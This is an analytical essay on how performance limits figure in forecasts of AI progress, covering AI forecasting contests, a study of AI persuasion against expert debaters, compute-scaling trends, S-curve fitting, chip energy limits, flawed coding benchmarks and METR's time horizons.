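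On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. One cup is weak evidence about small differences in skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such successes to exhibition matches. It was written before the final result by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen.

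The same forecaster says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He doubts that the systems are near the limit of their ability, because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as still being unable to open many web pages that people can read.

Betting results are another way to look for room to improve forecasts, since a forecaster can profit from a market only if its prices are wrong. Hindustan Times reports that the AI company FutureSearch had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June, and that a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second result was the sixth-best return in the history of the exchange, so it is better evidence of how the luckiest and most daring traders do than of the average quality of AI forecasts.

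The tests also cover only some kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters and may have passed them, but no test has yet shown a clear lead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or about to be, which is premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that superforecasters are close to the lowest achievable error, is harder to support than their forecasting prediction. If it were right, AI's improvement should slow sharply as it reached superforecasters' level,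 but so far AI has reached that level earlier than the trend projected.

### Persuasion against experts

Persuasion has no equivalent of p(1 − p), so researchers can only compare persuaders with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

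The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The "selected" laypeople had come top in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points:

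| Persuader | Change produced | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the second experiment only. Before that experiment, 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments clearly outdid the AI.

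The AI outperformed expert-coached champion debaters at persuasion because it wrote more and faster. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages to human length, its lead vanished (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The human results alone might have wrongly suggested that persuasion was close to its ceiling, since coaching barely improved the champions.

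The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at noticing which claims were false. So the human persuaders' main handicap was how slowly they found and typed facts, although Narayanan and Kapoor had expected speed to matter in few tasks outside games.

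The experiment's rules made this handicap worse. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers wanted to keep out AI-written text, but they acknowledge that people with prepared answers might do better. Even a simple tool, such as a good file of facts to paste from, might help a team close part of the gap. Persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts might also do better than these strangers, and the experiments didn't test speech.

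In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead was 1.5 points. For donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after four and a half months.

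These results contradict the general idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations. They don't settle the prediction itself, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. That objection is stronger when the amount is only £1, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey.

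## How limits have been used in forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor based their forecast about persuasion and geopolitics on a supposed limit to how well anyone could do. Most forecasts of AI progress instead extend a past trend without considering limits. This can work well until the trend gets close to a limit.

### What ten times the computing power was worth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected decades of records from five fields and compared performance with the computing power used. In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

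| Task | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points of GDT_TS | 87% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Temperature seven days ahead | 18 | error smaller by 0.30 °F | 73% |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

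The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that the fitted line explains. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power was responsible for about half or more of the progress in all five fields, and that steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power.

These correlations are between quantities that both rose over time, and such quantities can correlate closely even if neither causes the other. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the base-10 logarithm of their computing power grew by 0.14 a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the 242 in the table, although this ignores which program ran on which computer. Anything else that grew steadily over the same decades, such as programmers' knowledge of how to search efficiently, would also have correlated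 closely with the ratings.

One way to check whether computing drives performance is to compare changes instead of levels. If it does, an unusually large jump in computing should come with an unusually large jump in performance. When Thompson and colleagues tried this, the gain in chess fell to 93 Elo per tenfold increase in computing, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. The relationship was stronger in Go, at 209 Elo and 24%. In weather, it remained statistically significant for forecasts three days ahead but not four to seven. They note that the test is strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

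Their main argument for a causal link comes from weather forecasting rather than from these statistics. Forecasters test whether a bigger computer would help by running a calculation for longer than a real forecast would allow, and they use the results to justify buying one. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show that the coefficients in the table measure how much it helps.

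Experiments that change only the amount of computing give quite different figures. A gain of 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computing is about 73 per doubling. In the experiment with Stockfish 8, a doubling added 14 to 335 points, depending on how much the engine already searched. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues used tests by Rosetta@home, a project that spreads its calculations over tens of thousands of computers. With the method unchanged, ten times the computing raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the coefficients in their table, although they describe the gains in the text as 3% to 8%.

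The oil figure, a gain of 43 percentage points in drilling success for each tenfold increase in computing power, depends heavily on how the study adjusted for time. The study was meant to cover four companies but had usable data only for BP. It first removed a decline in drilling success of 14 percentage points a year, which it attributes to the easy wells running out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at the estimated rate would have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. A gain that large is possible only because the estimated decline over the same period was even larger.

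### Where AlphaFold and AI weather models left the trend

AlphaFold can't be tested against the protein trend because much of the trend's data comes from AlphaFold. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable computing figures for only five systems, including AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. They had to estimate the figure for AlphaFold 1 from another program.

The Rosetta@home tests provide a more independent comparison. Even if each tenfold increase in computing added 0.8 points, a gain of 20 points would take 25 such increases, far more computing than anyone could supply. AlphaFold 2 used a lot of computing, but its accuracy came from a new method that could turn computing and evolutionary data into better predictions. A 2018 forecast based on the older method's progress would have missed this improvement.

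AI weather models broke the trend in the opposite direction, by using much less computing for each forecast. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, which is four tenfold decreases in computing. They still match or beat physics-based models on common measures. On the historical trend, such a decrease would have added 1.3 °F to the error three days ahead, undoing nearly half of the improvement between 1972 and 2017, when the error fell from 5.8 to 3.0 °F. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI models' advantage, because it leaves out the computing needed to train them and to produce the weather records they learn from.

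Chess had a similar but less visible break. Thompson and colleagues cite a test that indicates a modern chess program could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer.

The fitted lines also have no ceiling. The best engine in the chess data was rated 3547, so the line passes 4000, the top of Regan's range for perfect play, after fewer than two more tenfold increases. The protein line would take AlphaFold 2's score from 92 to the maximum of 100 after little more than one tenfold increase, but top scores in the blind tests have hardly risen since 2020. The weather line reaches zero error after about nine tenfold increases. Forecasters therefore need to know when such a line will start to level off, and they usually estimate this by fitting a curve that does.

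### Fitting an S-curve

The standard choice is the logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first, slows down and levels off:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

M is the ceiling, α is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, when S reaches half of M. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost the same as

S(t) ≈ M e^(−αt₀) × e^(αt).

Early measurements can reveal α and the product M e^(−αt₀), but not the ceiling M and the midpoint t₀ separately, because a higher ceiling with a suitably later midpoint gives the same product.

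Here are two curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten, with the values rounded:

| Year | 100 / (1 + 101e^(−0.728t)) | 1000 / (1 + 999e^(−0.693t)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.07 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 8.08 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 77 | 204 |
| 10 | 93 | 506 |

The two curves differ by less than 3% over the first five measurements. If each measurement has an error of 5%, nobody can tell in year 4 which curve is right, but by year 10 one is more than five times as high as the other. The curves reach their midpoints in years 6.3 and 10, so all the early data come from before either has visibly bent.

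If the ceiling is known from another source, it determines the forecast. For example, if S is a percentage, it can't exceed 100, and the forecast for year 10 is 93. But the ceiling has to be fairly close to help. With a ceiling of a million, the forecast for year 10 would be 1,023, compared with 1,024 for unlimited exponential growth.

Studies of curve fitting also find that a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) used artificial data from a logistic curve and found that measurements from the early and middle parts left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* tabulates the uncertainty from about 35,000 fits to simulated data. Its rule of thumb applies only if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and are precise to better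 than 10%. Most people who want a forecast have much poorer data.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that estimated ceilings are also often too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. It suggests favouring the fit with the highest ceiling, and notes that some people trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint. In one of its examples, COVID-19 infections in the United States followed two S-curves in a row between March and July 2020. A ceiling fitted to the first would have been too low, however well the curve matched the data.

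Even the choice of what to plot can change the forecast. Modis (2007) fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and the two forecasts were "dramatically different". He chose between them partly on his view that the company was about halfway to filling its niche. That view is outside knowledge of the ceiling, though it isn't very firm.

### An S-curve for AI itself

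METR, a research non-profit, measures AI progress by a system's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do software tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025. Only three of the systems came out after that date, the last in November 2025, so there was little evidence that growth had begun to slow. The logistic curve's squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the researchers acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair. They chose their curve to minimise squared error, which depends mostly on the latest and longest horizons, while METR fitted the logarithms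 of the horizons.

The paper's second model offers a possible explanation for the apparent exponential growth. It treats a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. As the first levels off, growth comes from the second, so the product can keep growing almost exponentially until both have flattened. In this model, the midpoint of the reasoning curve falls on 6 June 2026, and ability plateaus unless another breakthrough starts a third curve.

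Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts Ge and colleagues' work first in a list of trends that people wrongly expected to flatten, because the next AI system released departed from their projected curve. The list also includes United Nations forecasts of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power, which kept predicting that a steady trend was about to level off. This is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their two-part model also gives similar projections to METR's until about 3 July 2026. METR's published series ended in May, too early to show whether the plateau arrived.

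For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the trend is seven years old, the chance that it continues for at least another x years is then

7 / (7 + x).

For two years, this gives a 78% chance that the trend continues and a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The rule is a reasonable default without other information, but the answer depends on when the trend began, and people date the start of rapid AI progress somewhat arbitrarily. Anyone who understands what drives the trend should be able to do better. The essay uses airspeed records as an example, and argues that a good engineer could have calculated the ramjet speed limit of about 3,500 km/h without fitting a curve to past records.

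### Physical limits on computing

Computing is one of the few inputs to AI progress with a physical ceiling. Today's computers use about a billion times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, which seems to leave enormous room for improvement. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of that improvement is possible with present chip technology.

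They added up two costs for each arithmetic operation:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²).

The first part is the energy needed to switch transistors. A transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to switch reliably, and Ho and colleagues assume that even a very simple operation requires 30 to 3,000 switches. The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the capacitance per metre of wire (C), the average length of a wire (L), the number of wires charged (N) and the voltage (V). Wires account for a larger share of the energy as chips shrink, because smaller transistors use less energy while a metre of wire needs about as much as before.

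One estimate, based on many random draws from the plausible range of each quantity, puts the limit on chips' energy efficiency at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per joule. That is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, when both are compared on the same kind of arithmetic. One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

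The date at which chips reach the limit is less uncertain than the limit itself. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings, or about 21 years from 2023, which gives 2044. If the estimated limit is off by a factor of five in either direction, the date moves by only about six years, so the range is roughly 2038 to 2050.

The limit barely affects a forecast to 2030, because the trend gives a sixfold improvement between 2023 and 2030 whether the ceiling is 40 or 1,000 times the starting point. It could matter a great deal in a forecast to 2060, but chips may work differently by then. The estimate of the limit covers only conventional chips that lose their stored energy as heat each time they switch. It excludes reversible computing, light-based connections between parts of a chip, and designs that calculate inside the memory.

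Even at the limit of efficiency, a company can increase its total computing by buying more chips and electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. As long as hardware costs about ten times as much as power, cheaper chips can keep making computing cheaper. If chips became ten times cheaper and power did not, the two costs would be about equal, and the energy limit would begin to determine how much computing a given budget could buy.

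Limits on software are harder to estimate. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, consider how far AI could improve if AI systems helped to build better ones, including by improving software. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. Nobody knows the least computation that a given level of skill requires. As the test on the 1994 computer showed, no law comparable to Landauer's principle determines how many bits a program has to erase to play good chess. An estimate for software therefore depends much more on judgement than one for chips does, and is a weaker reason to expect progress to stop at a particular point.

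### When the answer key is wrong

Forecasters usually track AI progress through benchmark scores, which can stop rising because the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems problems from real software projects and runs tests on the code they write. It became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024, but OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

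OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen from those that AI systems often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full set, so a flawless programmer who knew nothing about the tests would score about 84%, or less if the other 362 problems also contain errors.

A system can beat that ceiling if it has seen the answers, and the audit found that leading systems had seen some of the problems during training. So gains above about 84% may come from better memory of the benchmark instead of better programming.

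OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, had already dropped the test because some systems copied solutions from the projects' own histories. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum contributor reports independently checking the whole set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, sometimes because a task's test required the exact name the original programmer had chosen.

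One audit put the honest ceiling at about 70%, and the other put it at 76% to 85%. They probably differ because one auditor was stricter about what counted as a broken task, but either ceiling could mislead a forecaster. If scores rose quickly and then levelled off near 75%, an S-curve would fit them very well, but its ceiling would come from faults in the answer key rather than a limit on the systems. OpenAI uses such tests to help decide whether its systems are safe to release, so a false plateau could also lead it to underestimate what a system can do.

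### Four conditions for a useful limit

These examples suggest that a limit improves a forecast when it is stated as a number, is close to current performance, will not soon change with new data or equipment, and applies to a score that tracks the outcome people care about.

A limit stated without a number is only an impression that something is difficult. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. AlphaGo did it 19 years later. People knew that Go was much harder for computers than chess, but nobody had measured how much better a program would have to get or how quickly it could improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had the same weakness, because they gave no figure for the lowest possible error.

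An estimated limit also needs a margin of error. A 2005 paper put the maximum for the chips of its time at about 10 billion high-precision operations per second per watt. It gave no range, so Ho and colleagues could not tell whether later chips had contradicted it.

Lorenz's 1982 estimate of how much weather forecasts could improve held up well, and it shows that a limit is useful when it is close to present performance. An improvement of three days was small enough for forecasters to achieve within a few decades and large enough to be worth the effort. The energy limit on chips is too far from present performance to be useful in a forecast of a few years, even if the estimate of that limit is exactly right.

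New equipment can move a limit that seemed firm. In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's roadmap predicted that leakage, the current that escapes through transistors when they aren't switching, would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Leakage had grown from about 0.01% of the power used for switching to about 10% as transistors shrank to a tenth of their former size. But a 2014 study found that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy. A new type of transistor, the FinFET, leaked far less and became common in the 2010s. The forecasters had treated a property of one transistor design as a limit on all of them. Weather forecasters have similarly had to revise the two-week limit, because each estimate depends on the models available at the time.

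A forecast can also predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the outcome. This risk was smaller for the Deep Blue team because Elo measures success at winning games, which was the team's goal. When it planned the hardware to beat Kasparov, the team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, and Deep Blue won. The top scores in the 2024 blind test of protein structure prediction barely rose, but the score leaves out the side chains that matter for drug design.

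METR's method for estimating time horizons assumes that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the logarithm of human working time increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They replaced the assumed straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted the systems' successes better. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human working time, so tasks in that range were almost equally hard for AI.

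Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But a forecaster who treats every tenfold increase as equal progress will overestimate how much AI improved while its horizon was in the range where small improvements lengthen it a lot, and could mistake the slower growth that may follow for a sign that AI is nearing a ceiling.
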